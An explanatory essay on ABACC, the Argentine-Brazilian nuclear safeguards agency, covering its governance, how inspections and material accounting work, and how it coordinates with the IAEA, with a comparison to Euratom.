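A four-member Commission governs ABACC, and each government chooses two members. The Commission supervises the agency's work, approves the budget and detailed procedures, appoints the professional staff and draws up the list of inspectors. A Secretariat carries out its instructions. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, the Secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officials, supported by eleven administrative and auxiliary staff. The senior officials from the two countries alternate each year as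 Secretary and Deputy Secretary. Because the office is in Rio de Janeiro, the treaty gave Argentina the first turn as Secretary.

Having the office in Brazil could also have given the Brazilian authorities power over Argentine staff. The treaty therefore required a separate agreement on the privileges and immunities of ABACC and its officials in Brazil. President Itamar Franco put that agreement into effect by decree in March 1994 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil*, 1994).

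The governments share control of the inspectors less directly. Each government proposes candidates, the Commission decides who goes on the list, and the Secretariat picks from the list for each mission, sending Argentines to Brazilian plants and Brazilians to Argentine ones. In 2024 the list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and the Secretariat called on 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines. The inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries and join ABACC only for particular missions, during which they answer to the Secretariat alone. Because their careers depend on employers at home and not on the government whose plant they are checking, there is reason to expect them to report what they find, unless their own government doesn't want them to.

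The treaty sets no voting rule. Article XI lets the Commission write its own, but with two members from each country, it has few options. A majority of the four members is at least three, so it must include someone from each side. A decision by majority therefore needs the consent of both governments, unless a member votes against the wishes of the government that chose him. A casting vote for the chairman would break ties, but it would also allow the government without the chair to be outvoted, and the treaty does not provide for one.

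Under any such rule, ordinary business needs consent as much as accusations do. Brazil's two members could hold up the budget or a senior appointment. They could also keep an Argentine off the list of inspectors for Brazilian plants, though states under IAEA safeguards can refuse individual inspectors too. Some rules are harder still to change. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the SCCC consists of two documents. The Commission can update the General Procedures, which contain the working detail. The basic guidelines, such as the point at which uranium first comes under control, are in the annex to the treaty, and the governments can change them only by amending the treaty and ratifying the amendment. The paper, whose authors work for ABACC, compares the annex to a clause set in stone. Requiring ratification protects each country from a gradual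 tightening or loosening of the rules that it has not agreed to, but it also lets either government block an improvement.

### Who pays

Under Article XVI, the two countries provide the funds "on an equitable basis". The Portuguese original also uses "equitable" rather than "equal", and the treaty has no formula. The Secretariat drafts the budget and the Commission approves it, so the governments must agree on the amount and on what counts as fair.

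Argentina and Brazil could reasonably disagree about how to divide the cost of inspections. At the end of 2024, by ABACC's count, Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities under inspection and Brazil had 25, but inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil that year and 156 in Argentina. A split by number of facilities would charge Argentina two thirds of the cost, while a split by inspection days would charge Brazil about 71 per cent. The figures for 2024 were also unusual, because the operators of Brazil's Angra 2 power station spent several months moving used fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously. Paying half each would avoid the argument and match the equal division of posts, but the treaty does not require it.

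Argentina and Brazil have accepted the same inspection criteria, which can produce many more inspections in one country than in the other. Under the annex, the level of control at a plant depends on factors such as the kind and amount of material there and how quickly someone could convert it for use in a weapon. The difference in inspection days therefore does not show that ABACC treats Brazil more strictly. Brazil had 15 unannounced inspections in 2024, compared with two in Argentina. Brazil might have found such numbers harder to accept from an agency in which it had no equal say.

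### From a discrepancy to an accusation

Suppose Argentine inspectors at a Brazilian plant find less uranium than its books show. They first try to explain the difference, which may come from a clerical mistake or an imprecise measurement. They then write a report listing what they have and have not resolved. Gonzalez and colleagues note that the report has to be detailed and conclusive because the inspectors go back to their ordinary jobs, and others must be able to follow up without them.

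ABACC's permanent technical staff, made up of Argentines and Brazilians, then evaluate the report and the measurements. They send their conclusions to the national safeguards authority, in this case Brazil's, and pursue any discrepancy at once, with an urgency that depends on the type and quantity of material and the plant's strategic importance. If nobody can explain the missing uranium, the discrepancy may become an "anomaly", which the Secretariat reports to the Commission.

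The treaty is stricter than this account of the practice. Article XIII requires the Secretariat to tell the Commission immediately of any discrepancy it finds in a country's records, while Gonzalez and colleagues describe it reporting only anomalies. Sorting out simple errors first is sensible, since four commissioners can't usefully study every wrong entry. But it gives the Secretariat some discretion over when a problem becomes political. It also alerts the authorities of the country under suspicion early, giving them time to correct an honest mistake or, in a worse case, prepare an explanation.

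The Commission must inform the country concerned of the anomaly, and that country must then take the measures needed to correct it. The treaty sets no deadline and does not list the measures. If the Commission concludes that a country has broken its commitments, it informs both governments. It cannot impose a fine or close a plant, and the treaty provides for no court or arbitrator. Under Article XVIII, the two governments settle disagreements about the treaty's meaning and application through diplomacy.

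If the breach is serious, Article XIX allows the other country to terminate the agreement or suspend all or part of it, but it must notify the Secretaries-General of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Either country can also withdraw without giving a reason by sending the other a diplomatic note, and the withdrawal takes effect six months after the other receives it. Members of the NPT can leave on three months' notice, but they must state what extraordinary events led them to do so.

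### When the accused has half the votes

The obvious weakness is that Brazil's two commissioners would help decide whether Brazil had broken the treaty. They could dispute the measurements, ask for more inspections or refuse to call the facts a breach. The other two commissioners could not overrule them unless the Commission's rules allowed two members to act alone.

The scope of this veto depends on how one reads Article XI. The article gives the Commission the function of informing a country of anomalies, and Argentina could argue that passing on a report from the Secretariat is a duty that needs no vote. But someone has to judge whether the facts amount to non-compliance, which the treaty does not define, and the members from the accused country could block that finding.

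A body that decides by majority can condemn a state over its objection, as the IAEA's Board of Governors can. Argentina and Brazil were unlikely to open their secret plants to a new agency in which their oldest rival might outvote them. A neutral fifth commissioner would have given an outsider the deciding vote, which both countries were trying to avoid. Equal control made the inspections acceptable to both, but a formal verdict against either became unlikely.

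### What the other country can do alone

Even if one country vetoes the verdict, the other can still know the facts. In the example above, Argentines made the measurements, and six Argentine officials work in the Secretariat that evaluated those measurements. A Brazilian Secretary who wanted to suppress the report would have an Argentine deputy, and two of the four commissioners who should receive it are from Argentina.

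Under Article XIX, serious non-compliance entitles the other country to act without a finding by the Commission, and in practice that country decides for itself whether the breach is serious. It could invent a breach, and the accused country would have no tribunal in which to clear its name. But either country can leave on six months' notice without giving reasons, so a false charge would do little more than let the accuser act sooner.

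Article XIV forbids commissioners, officials and inspectors to reveal confidential information about either country's nuclear programme, even after they leave, so an Argentine inspector could not freely pass the layout of a Brazilian plant to the ministry in Buenos Aires. But each country punishes offences by its own nationals, and Argentina would have little reason to prosecute an inspector who had warned it of a Brazilian bomb. Argentina could also notify the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty without publishing details of the plant, though outsiders would then have to take much of the accusation on trust.

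A more serious objection is that ending the agreement is a poor remedy, because the country that ends it loses its inspectors' access just when it most needs to know what its neighbour is doing. Suspending only part of the treaty might preserve some access, but the accused country would probably suspend something in return. A violator would be deterred by what its neighbour might do afterwards, such as protest publicly, cut off cooperation or build up its own nuclear capability. Deterrence therefore depends on each country being strong enough to hurt the other, which equal seats at the shared agency in Rio de Janeiro cannot guarantee.

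A government might also prefer not to act, as when Argentina chose not to press Brazil over the Cachimbo shafts in 1986. Today a government in that position would have its own inspectors' figures, which would be harder for officials to ignore than a newspaper report. But no treaty can force a government to confront a friendly one, and two governments that both wanted to hide something could do so even more easily.

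The IAEA reduces this risk because it draws its own conclusions about both countries. Gonzalez and colleagues note that ABACC periodically sends the IAEA inspection reports, and the IAEA's Board can act on a breach without the consent of either government. Argentina and Brazil would also remain bound by the NPT if the Bilateral Agreement ended.

No publicly known breach has tested these provisions. By 2024 ABACC had, by its own count, carried out more than 3,500 inspections, and in its report for that year the Secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. This record is good evidence that equal control has not stopped the routine work, but much weaker evidence of how the four commissioners would behave if uranium went missing.

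## How inspectors from one country check the other

An ABACC inspection begins with documents that a plant's operator files well in advance, and it ends only when the agency has settled every question the inspectors raised. Suppose, for example, that a Brazilian factory makes fuel for power stations from uranium enriched to 4 per cent. Its workers press uranium oxide powder into pellets, load the pellets into metal rods and bundle the rods into fuel assemblies. Because the factory is in Brazil, its inspectors come from Argentina.

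### What the operator declares

Before the first uranium arrives, the operator fills in a technical questionnaire about the plant's layout and how uranium moves through it. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that an Application Manual then sets out in detail how the common rules apply to that plant. Inspectors visit to check whether the building matches the questionnaire. They return from time to time because the operator could later add a door or pipe through which uranium might leave unmeasured. ABACC counts these design visits separately from inspections.

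The two governments made their common system compatible with the IAEA's standard agreement, so the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines most of the terms. The operator keeps a ledger of all the uranium on the site, operating records such as scale calibrations, and supporting papers such as delivery notes and laboratory results. Under the IAEA's rules, a government reports every receipt and shipment within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. After each stocktaking, the government also sends a list of every batch and a statement of the overall balance. ABACC receives such reports through the national authorities and processed 579 of them in 2024.

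The inspectors check the reports against the operator's books, and the books against the uranium in the building. Both checks are necessary, because the reports and books could agree even if uranium had been removed.

### Inspectors on loan from their employers

The Argentines who visit the Brazilian factory are part-time inspectors with jobs in Argentina's nuclear sector. According to *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (Nicolás, 1997), the agency had about 35 inspectors from each country in its early years, and most worked for the national nuclear authorities or other official bodies. Some also inspected plants at home, under different procedures. Others were experts in measurement or in running a certain type of plant, and had little experience of auditing accounts.

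Nicolás, who worked for ABACC, designed its audit so that inspectors could finish it during the visit, using forms that were easy to fill in and easy for somebody else to check. The agency now runs regular courses on safeguards, auditing, seals and cameras. It trained 51 inspectors in 2024, and ten new Argentine inspectors took the general course in October 2026.

ABACC maintains that people from the industry inspect more effectively. That is plausible, since someone who has worked in a fuel factory knows roughly how much scrap a pellet press produces and will notice an odd figure. But ABACC offers no comparison with full-time inspectors, and part-timers get less practice. In 2024 the 55 inspectors whom the Secretariat called up worked a total of 543 days, or about ten days each.

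The average also combines two very different figures. Argentine inspectors averaged nearly 14 days each in Brazil, and Brazilian inspectors about six each in Argentina. Under cross-inspection, the country with less to inspect at home supplies more of the labour. In 2024 that was Argentina, so Argentine employers had to spare their staff for longer.

The arrangement also makes the people on both sides of an inspection colleagues. An Argentine who inspects in Brazil this month may work at a plant that Brazilians will inspect next month. This gives him a reason to be polite, and perhaps lenient. He also knows that if he wastes his hosts' time with pointless questions, Brazilian inspectors may do the same to him. It is hard to tell from outside which of these motives matters more.

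### Checking the books

The audit covers the period since the last inspection. Before the visit, ABACC's software prints forms already filled in with the agency's figures. In the procedure Nicolás describes, the inspectors first compare the ledger with the delivery notes and other supporting papers. They then check that the total for the date of the last inspection still matches the one the previous inspectors recorded, which stops the operator from quietly rewriting old entries.

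Suppose that total was 20,000 kilograms of uranium. Since then the operator has reported receiving 9,000 kilograms and shipping 7,000. The ledger also shows a shipment of 1,000 kilograms last week, too recent for the operator to have reported. The inspectors check each of these movements and calculate a new total of 21,000 kilograms, which should match the total in the operator's ledger. If the ledger shows 20,950, someone has made a mistake or an entry is missing, and the inspectors try to find the cause before they leave.

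They give every difference a two-part code. A letter records whether it changes the total stock, and a number gives the type:

1. ABACC copied a figure wrongly into its own database.
2. Someone rounded a figure.
3. The operator has not reported a movement, but the report is not yet due.
4. The report is already late, or the operator has corrected an old entry.
5. Nobody could explain the difference during the visit.

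The list starts with ABACC's own mistakes, which is sensible because the hosts may suspect the inspectors of trying to find fault. It also separates late reports from missing material. A dozen late reports from one factory are an administrative problem, but a single unexplained entry that changes the stock could be much more serious.

At the end of the visit, the operator or the national authority signs the summary form. The signature covers only the ledger totals on the dates of the previous and current inspections, so the operator does not have to endorse the inspectors' findings, but it does commit him to a total that he cannot easily change later. The inspectors leave him a copy of the form. They do not sign or copy his ledger, a rule that ABACC added after about three years of inspections.

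Nicolás reports that leaving a copy helped resolve open questions faster, and that comparing totals caught mistakes in the inspectors' own forms and sometimes in the operators' books. His account is almost thirty years old, and he was assessing his own procedure. ABACC's *Our Work* describes newer software, which ABACC wrote for audits its inspectors carry out with the IAEA's. ABACC carried out 95 audits in 2024.

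### Checking the uranium

Once the inspectors have found the records in order, they count the drums, rods and assemblies and compare the identification numbers with the operator's list. They then weigh and measure a random selection, because measuring everything would take too long.

The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of fraud, and each calls for a different kind of measurement. In the largest, most or all of the uranium in a container is missing, and the container may hold sand or steel instead. A hand-held radiation detector will usually reveal this within minutes. In the second, someone has taken only part of the contents, so inspectors have to measure how much uranium is there. In the smallest, someone has taken a little from each of many containers, and only very precise measurement can detect the loss.

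Inspectors use non-destructive methods for quick checks. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and inspectors can estimate the enrichment from the strength of the signal. They can also scan along a finished fuel rod to see whether it is full of pellets. For precise results, they send a small sample to a laboratory, where chemists dissolve it to measure its uranium content and use a mass spectrometer to separate the isotopes by weight. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 non-destructive measurements but took only 49 samples for laboratory analysis.

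Inspectors also check the operator's instruments, which produce most of the figures in the books. An inspector may watch the staff calibrate a scale or ask them to measure a standard of known value. If a scale always reads half a per cent too high, repeating the measurement does not reveal the error.

Seals and cameras reduce inspectors' work at the next visit. If the seal they put on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record what happens in places such as fuel stores. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Equipment at four power stations transmits its status to headquarters, so technicians can repair a fault before ABACC loses track of the material.

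Accounts cover only uranium that somebody has declared. To look for other activity, inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories examine the collected particles one by one. A few particles of highly enriched uranium would need explaining in a factory that declares enrichment to only 4 per cent. ABACC took 56 of these wipe samples in 2024. They can expose undeclared work at a site the inspectors visit, but they help much less in finding a secret plant elsewhere.

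### The material balance

Usually once a year, the factory takes stock of all its uranium. The inspectors come during the stocktaking or soon after it, and the results go into a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA's version also includes every other increase and decrease, such as uranium lost in waste. Suppose the factory starts the year with 20 tonnes, receives 100 and ships 98. It should have 22 tonnes left. If the staff find 21.95 tonnes, 50 kilograms of uranium, containing 2 kilograms of uranium-235, are unaccounted for.

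The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero in a store of finished fuel assemblies, because people can count assemblies without error. It is almost never zero in a factory that handles powder, because powder collects inside pipes, instruments are slightly inaccurate, and a sample never matches its drum exactly. Inspectors therefore need to know how large the difference can be before they should suspect theft.

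Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which they can no longer rule out that someone could make one explosive device. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 per cent or more. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further and would lose some in the process. At 4 per cent enrichment, nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium cont

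ain 75 kilograms of uranium-235, far too much to carry out by hand.

The IAEA expects a uranium fuel factory to close its uranium balance with a standard deviation, or typical error, of about 0.3 per cent. It based this benchmark on operating experience in the 1970s. For a factory that handles 100 tonnes of uranium a year, containing 4,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the typical error is 12 kilograms of uranium-235.

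If the evaluators want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any figure below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 20 kilograms. A thief who took exactly 20 kilograms would escape half the time, because measurement errors would push the result below the limit as often as above it. The evaluators can be 95 per cent sure of detecting a loss only if it is another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.29 standard deviations, or about 40 kilograms. This is well below the 75 kilograms that matter.

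At a bigger factory with equally good instruments, the error in kilograms grows with the amount of uranium:

| Uranium handled in a year | Uranium-235 in it | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 4,000 kg | 12 kg | about 40 kg | over 99% |
| 200 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 24 kg | about 79 kg | about 93% |
| 400 tonnes | 16,000 kg | 48 kg | about 158 kg | about 47% |

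At 200 tonnes, the annual balance alone narrowly misses the 95 per cent standard. At 400 tonnes, its chance of detecting the loss would be slightly below half. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 95 per cent detection rate were chosen for this example. The IAEA gives 1 per cent as a typical false-alarm rate, and with that stricter rule the detectable loss at the 100-tonne factory rises to about 48 kilograms. The balance then falls short of the standard at about 157 tonnes a year instead of 190. Reducing false accusations therefore increases the chance of missing a real theft, and two governments with equal votes would have to accept that trade-off together.

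A thief could also spread the theft over several years. If he took 20 kilograms a year from the 100-tonne factory, he would have 80 kilograms after four years. The balance would trigger an alarm in about half of those years, and the operator might explain each one away. Evaluators can guard against this by adding up the annual figures. If each year's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the four-year total would reveal the theft about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors' work with calibration standards matters a good deal because errors from the same badly calibrated scale would add up from year to year, and the chance of detection would fall to about half.

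All this assumes that the operator's figures are honest. A thief who records his removals has to hope that the missing amount is small enough to pass as measurement error. If he leaves the books unchanged, the balance will look perfect, but some drums will hold less than recorded, and the inspectors may measure one of them. He could also record the missing uranium as waste, which is hard to measure. The IAEA expects an error of 25 per cent for a separate waste store. Inspectors therefore have to check the operator's waste as well as the material he sells.

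### What happens to a discrepancy

Under the procedure of the 1990s, the Argentine inspectors went to ABACC's headquarters after the visit to write their report. They gave copies of the forms to the accounting staff, who discussed any doubts with them before the inspectors returned to their regular jobs. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, inspectors must also judge whether their checks were the right ones for the plant. An inspector who thinks a camera points the wrong way is expected to record that.

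The permanent staff then make their own evaluation, as they would for the missing uranium in the previous section's example. Most differences are much more routine. If the inspectors found a shipment that the operator had not yet reported, the staff wait for the report and compare it with the inspectors' figures. If ABACC made the mistake, it corrects its database. If nobody could explain a difference during the visit, the inspectors ask the operator or the national authority to explain it in writing.

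An inspection stayed flagged in the database until the staff had settled every discrepancy from it. At the start of each month, ABACC sent each national authority a list of its country's open discrepancies and its faulty or late reports. Each item stayed on the list until someone resolved it. This put modest pressure on officials, who would find it awkward to claim they had forgotten a question they received every month.

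A large unexplained discrepancy in the material balance is more serious than a bookkeeping difference. The IAEA immediately classes it as a possible anomaly, a sign that someone may have diverted material or that inspectors can no longer reach a conclusion. It does the same with refusal of access and tampering with its seals or cameras. If ABACC's staff could not resolve such a case, it would go to the four commissioners.

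### Visits between stocktakings

Uranium could disappear in the many months between annual stocktakings. How much this matters depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into parts for a bomb. Assuming the bomb-maker has already built and tested the necessary equipment, the IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for the plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have more time to detect a loss at the hypothetical fuel factory than they would at a plutonium store.

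The inspections described so far are inventory inspections, which accompany the stocktaking and allow ABACC to close the annual balance. Interim inspections take place between stocktakings, so that inspectors can confirm, for example, that a reactor's used fuel is still there without waiting for the end of the year.

Short-notice random inspections are better suited to a fuel factory. The operator regularly sends details of receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. The inspectors pick a date at random and arrive with little warning. By then the operator has already declared what should be in the building, and has no time to adjust the records or borrow material from another plant to fill a gap. Scheduled inspections are vulnerable to borrowing, because two factories could show inspectors the same drums on different days. Random visits also mean that any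 shipment could be inspected, even though the inspectors see only some of them. This makes up for some of what the annual balance misses at a large plant.

The host gets no warning of an unannounced inspection until the inspectors arrive. Argentina and Brazil control the Secretariat equally, and half of its officials are Brazilian, so an inspection in Brazil is a surprise only if those officials also keep the date secret. Enrichment plants need further arrangements because their operators hide some equipment from inspectors.

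### The inspections of 2024 and 2025

ABACC carried out 112 inspections and 61 design visits in 2024. It puts interim and short-notice inspections in one category:

| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory inspections | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
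| Design visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Argentina had more inventory inspections because it has twice as many facilities as Brazil, many of them small laboratories and storage sites. Brazil had only slightly more inspections overall, but they took far more time. Much of the extra time went to the transfer of used fuel at Angra 2. Fuel is difficult to check again once it is inside a closed storage container, so inspectors need to follow it as it is loaded. ABACC used unattended instruments for part of this work.

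The annual report for 2024 contains some small inconsistencies. Its summary gives 76 facilities under safeguards, while the detailed table lists 75. The Secretary writes that total inspection effort rose by nearly 40 per cent over 2023. The summary puts that rise at 60 per cent and gives 40 per cent as the rise in the inspectors' "availability", a wider count of their days. ABACC gives the wider count as 1,222 days, but the figures for the two countries add up to 1,212. Gonzalez and colleagues reported 874 days for 2023, including travel, preparation and follow-up. Either figure for 2024 is about 40 per cent higher than that, so the Secretary was probably using the wider count.

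ABACC reports that its inspectors carried out 119 inspections in 2025. It had 98 inspectors on its list, 75 facilities under safeguards and 45 of its own cameras in place. Inspections have roughly kept up with the amount of nuclear material. ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* lists 107 inspections and 4,226 significant quantities of material for that year. By 2025, inspections had risen 11 per cent and material 13 per cent, to 4,780 significant quantities.

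That total is a better measure of the inspectors' task than of how many bombs Argentina and Brazil could soon make. The inspectors have to notice if even one of the 4,780 significant quantities goes missing. But ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one significant quantity, and so do 8 kilograms of plutonium inside radioactive used fuel. A government would need an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make either usable in a weapon.

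## How the bilateral system joined IAEA safeguards

Since March 1994 the IAEA has checked the same nuclear material as ABACC, in the same plants and where possible on the same visits. Argentina and Brazil agreed to this quickly. Their foreign ministers signed the Bilateral Agreement in July 1991. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Quadripartite Agreement on 7 December, and Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed it in Vienna on 13 December. The Bilateral Agreement, which created ABACC, had come into force only the day before. Both governments had refused for about twenty years to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, but they accepted it before ABACC had started work.

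### Why they wanted the IAEA as well

Menem and Collor had already announced in November 1990 that they would seek a joint agreement with the IAEA. Gonzalez and colleagues call this a political decision to show other countries that both programmes were peaceful. ABACC could assure each country about the other's programme, but it could not rule out that the two countries were covering for each other.

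The two governments also had a commercial reason to accept IAEA safeguards. Since 1978, American law had required these safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and in April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition. Inspections by ABACC alone would not have met it, but an agreement with the IAEA would, and the governments could sign one while still rejecting the NPT.

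The wording of the Quadripartite Agreement made it easier to defend at home. Its preamble does not mention the NPT and names the two countries' own common system, the SCCC, as the basis of the agreement. The inspections were still as broad as those the NPT requires, because Article 1 covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. By December 1991, the two governments had gained a different legal route to the same inspections, with their own agency as a party. This suggests that they had objected more to the NPT's two classes of member than to inspection itself, although both also had secret plants to protect in the 1970s and 1980s.

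### Rewriting the rules

The presidents approved the first version of the SCCC in 1990, when both countries had only the older IAEA agreements for single items, based on INFCIRC/66. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, officials made that version compatible with INFCIRC/66 and then prepared a second version to fit INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for NPT members.

Under INFCIRC/66, inspectors have to know where an item came from, because inspections cover a reactor bought from Germany but not a home-made centrifuge. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA instead keeps one inventory for each country of all its nuclear material, "irrespective of its origin". Inspection begins when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

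The newer model also divides plants into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. For each area, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for over a period and how accurate that figure is. If ABACC had drawn its boundaries elsewhere or closed its accounts on other dates, the IAEA could not have compared the results and would have had to start again.

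Under Article 23 of the new agreement, the IAEA suspended the older safeguards agreements it had made with Argentina or Brazil alone. Where an older agreement also included a supplier country, the IAEA had to consult that country before suspending it. Argentina's and Brazil's earlier promises not to use imported items for any military purpose remained in force. Those promises are stricter than the new agreement, which bans nuclear explosives but not naval propulsion.

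### What the IAEA can do

ABACC handles much of the daily business between the IAEA and the two states. It collects the operators' reports from the national authorities, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a statement of changes every month. To appoint an inspector, the IAEA sends the name to the two governments through ABACC, and they have thirty days to reply, also through ABACC. If they object, the IAEA proposes someone else. If repeated refusals hold up inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

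Article 2 requires the IAEA to be able to verify the SCCC's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations, and to take account of how well the SCCC works. Article 3 requires both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication. These duties are in tension because the surest way to check a measurement is to repeat it.

The agreement handles this by letting ABACC earn a lighter load of IAEA inspections. It first sets a ceiling on the IAEA's routine work. For a reactor the ceiling is 50 inspector-days a year. For a factory handling uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, it is 100 days plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. At enrichments of 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The 100-tonne fuel factory in the previous section,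 working at 4 per cent, would count as

100,000 kg × 0.04² = 160 effective kilograms

and so the IAEA could spend at most 100 + (0.4 × 160) = 164 inspector-days there each year.

ABACC partly determines how far the IAEA's inspection effort stays below the ceiling. Article 79 lists what the IAEA should consider, including how promptly reports arrive, whether they match the IAEA's own measurements, and how far plant operators are independent of ABACC's safeguards. Independence matters because ABACC borrows its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear sectors. The parties then record the estimated inspection effort for each plant in a subsidiary agreement. The estimate holds only while ABACC does its share of the work, so the IAEA could ask to inspect more if ABACC's standards fell.

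The Board's powers are much stronger than those of ABACC's Commission, where each country has half the seats. Article 14 allows the Board to call on the state or ABACC to take an essential and urgent step without delay, even during a legal dispute. Under Article 15, the Board may act if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, without having to prove diversion. It can report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly under the IAEA's Statute, which also provides for cutting off assistance and suspending a member's rights. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

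Under the Quadripartite Agreement, Argentina and Brazil can take most disputes to a tribunal of five arbitrators. The two countries and ABACC choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the chairman. But Article 22 excludes findings by the IAEA's Board under Article 15, so a country cannot appeal to the tribunal against the most serious accusation. The two governments had refused to let a neutral fifth member decide cases in ABACC, but in this agreement they accepted a Board on which neither has a veto. A deadlock in ABACC's Commission therefore does not prevent the Board from ruling against a violator.

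Under Article 17, each party pays its own costs, and the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. An inspector with doubts about a drum therefore does not have to persuade the host country to fund the test. These rules also give the IAEA a financial reason to rely on ABACC's work when it can.

### Shared samples and separate conclusions

Under a protocol to the agreement, each agency must reach its own conclusions, but the two should work jointly wherever feasible. At the Brazilian fuel factory, for instance, the two teams would agree on the date and use the same random selection of drums. They would sample those drums together, and each agency would have its own share of the samples analysed. ABACC would send the IAEA its inspection report, and the IAEA would later tell ABACC its results and its conclusion for each material balance area.

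The agencies can also share cameras, with each reviewing the recordings for itself. Sharing saves money and spares the operator a second interruption, but it makes the two agencies' conclusions less independent than they look. Someone who tampered with a shared camera, or learned in advance which drums the inspectors would choose, could deceive both agencies at once. The IAEA has the right to use its own instruments and apply its own seals, which reduces this risk if it does so often enough.

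Comparing results also requires laboratories whose measurements agree. ABACC relies on a network of Argentine and Brazilian laboratories, and in September 2024 it discussed with IAEA specialists how these laboratories could take part in the IAEA's comparison programme. ABACC and the IAEA also discussed a method developed with ABACC for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* (2025) describes an October 2025 review at the IAEA that included the network's results from tests in which laboratories around the world analyse identical samples. Such tests help show whether a difference between two results comes from the drum or from a laboratory.

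Gonzalez and colleagues write that joint guidelines for routine inspections significantly improved cooperation. The agencies revise the guidelines as ABACC's abilities change and as they reconsider how to divide the cost. Disagreements that the technical staff cannot settle go to a Liaison Committee of the four parties, which also reviews how much inspection each plant needs. The committee includes diplomats as well as technical officials. ABACC hosted the committee's 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026, with officials from the IAEA, the two nuclear regulators and both foreign ministries.

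The committee's authority is less clear. ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23° Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025), which carries the Argentine regulator's account of the previous year's meeting in Buenos Aires, describes the committee as a body that makes political and technical decisions. The protocol gives it a weaker role. It reviews the coordination, examines new methods, and may make proposals to the parties when a problem persists. In practice it probably decides a good deal, because the people who would have to approve its proposals attend its meetings or work for people who do.

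The protocol requires the Liaison Committee to meet at least once a year, and ABACC's *17th Meeting of the Liaison Committee of the Quadripartite Safeguards Agreement* describes the meetings as annual. The committee has met only 24 times in more than 32 years, although it has kept to the schedule recently. Its workload is likely to grow. According to ABACC's *21st Meeting of the Liaison Committee (LC) of the Quadripartite Safeguards Agreement* (2023), delegates in Vienna expected the new nuclear installations in both countries to make safeguards harder to apply.

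### The older European system

Western Europe had a regional nuclear inspectorate before Argentina and Brazil did. Six states there founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 and gave it its own inspectors. When its members without nuclear weapons prepared to join the NPT, they insisted that the IAEA verify Euratom's findings instead of inspecting as if Euratom did not exist. The resulting 1973 agreement resembles the Quadripartite Agreement in many respects.

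Argentina and Brazil wanted the same standing as Euratom. Article 2 of their protocol does not name Euratom, but it promises the two countries and ABACC treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives to other states and regional systems. The comparison covers only systems whose independence and technical effectiveness are comparable to ABACC's, so the IAEA could still inspect more heavily in Argentina and Brazil if it judged ABACC the weaker inspectorate.

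Euratom's inspectors are permanent officials of the European Commission who come from many countries, and their careers do not depend on a national nuclear authority. ABACC had only ten permanent technical staff in the mid-1990s and borrowed the rest, according to *Regional Safeguards Arrangements* by Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues. By the usual test of independence from governments and industry, Euratom is the stronger institution. ABACC relies instead on the inspectors' nationality, which does little against cheating by both countries together, so it needs the IAEA more than Euratom does.

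In their paper, Marzo and colleagues, who worked for ABACC and the two national authorities, present the small staff as an advantage. They argue that a regional agency costs much less and can fit its methods to each plant, because it does not have to treat facilities all over the world alike. For example, ABACC normally made four visits a year to CONUAR, a fuel factory in Argentina, which took 21 inspector-days. At a small Brazilian enrichment plant, it made nine visits a year, three of them unannounced, which took about 30 inspector-days.

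The point about fitting methods to plants is reasonable, but part of the saving arises because the national authorities bear some of the cost. Marzo and colleagues note that these authorities had to expand their inspection staff to serve ABACC, and that this double role had caused several discussions and adjustments. A fair comparison with Euratom should include those staff.

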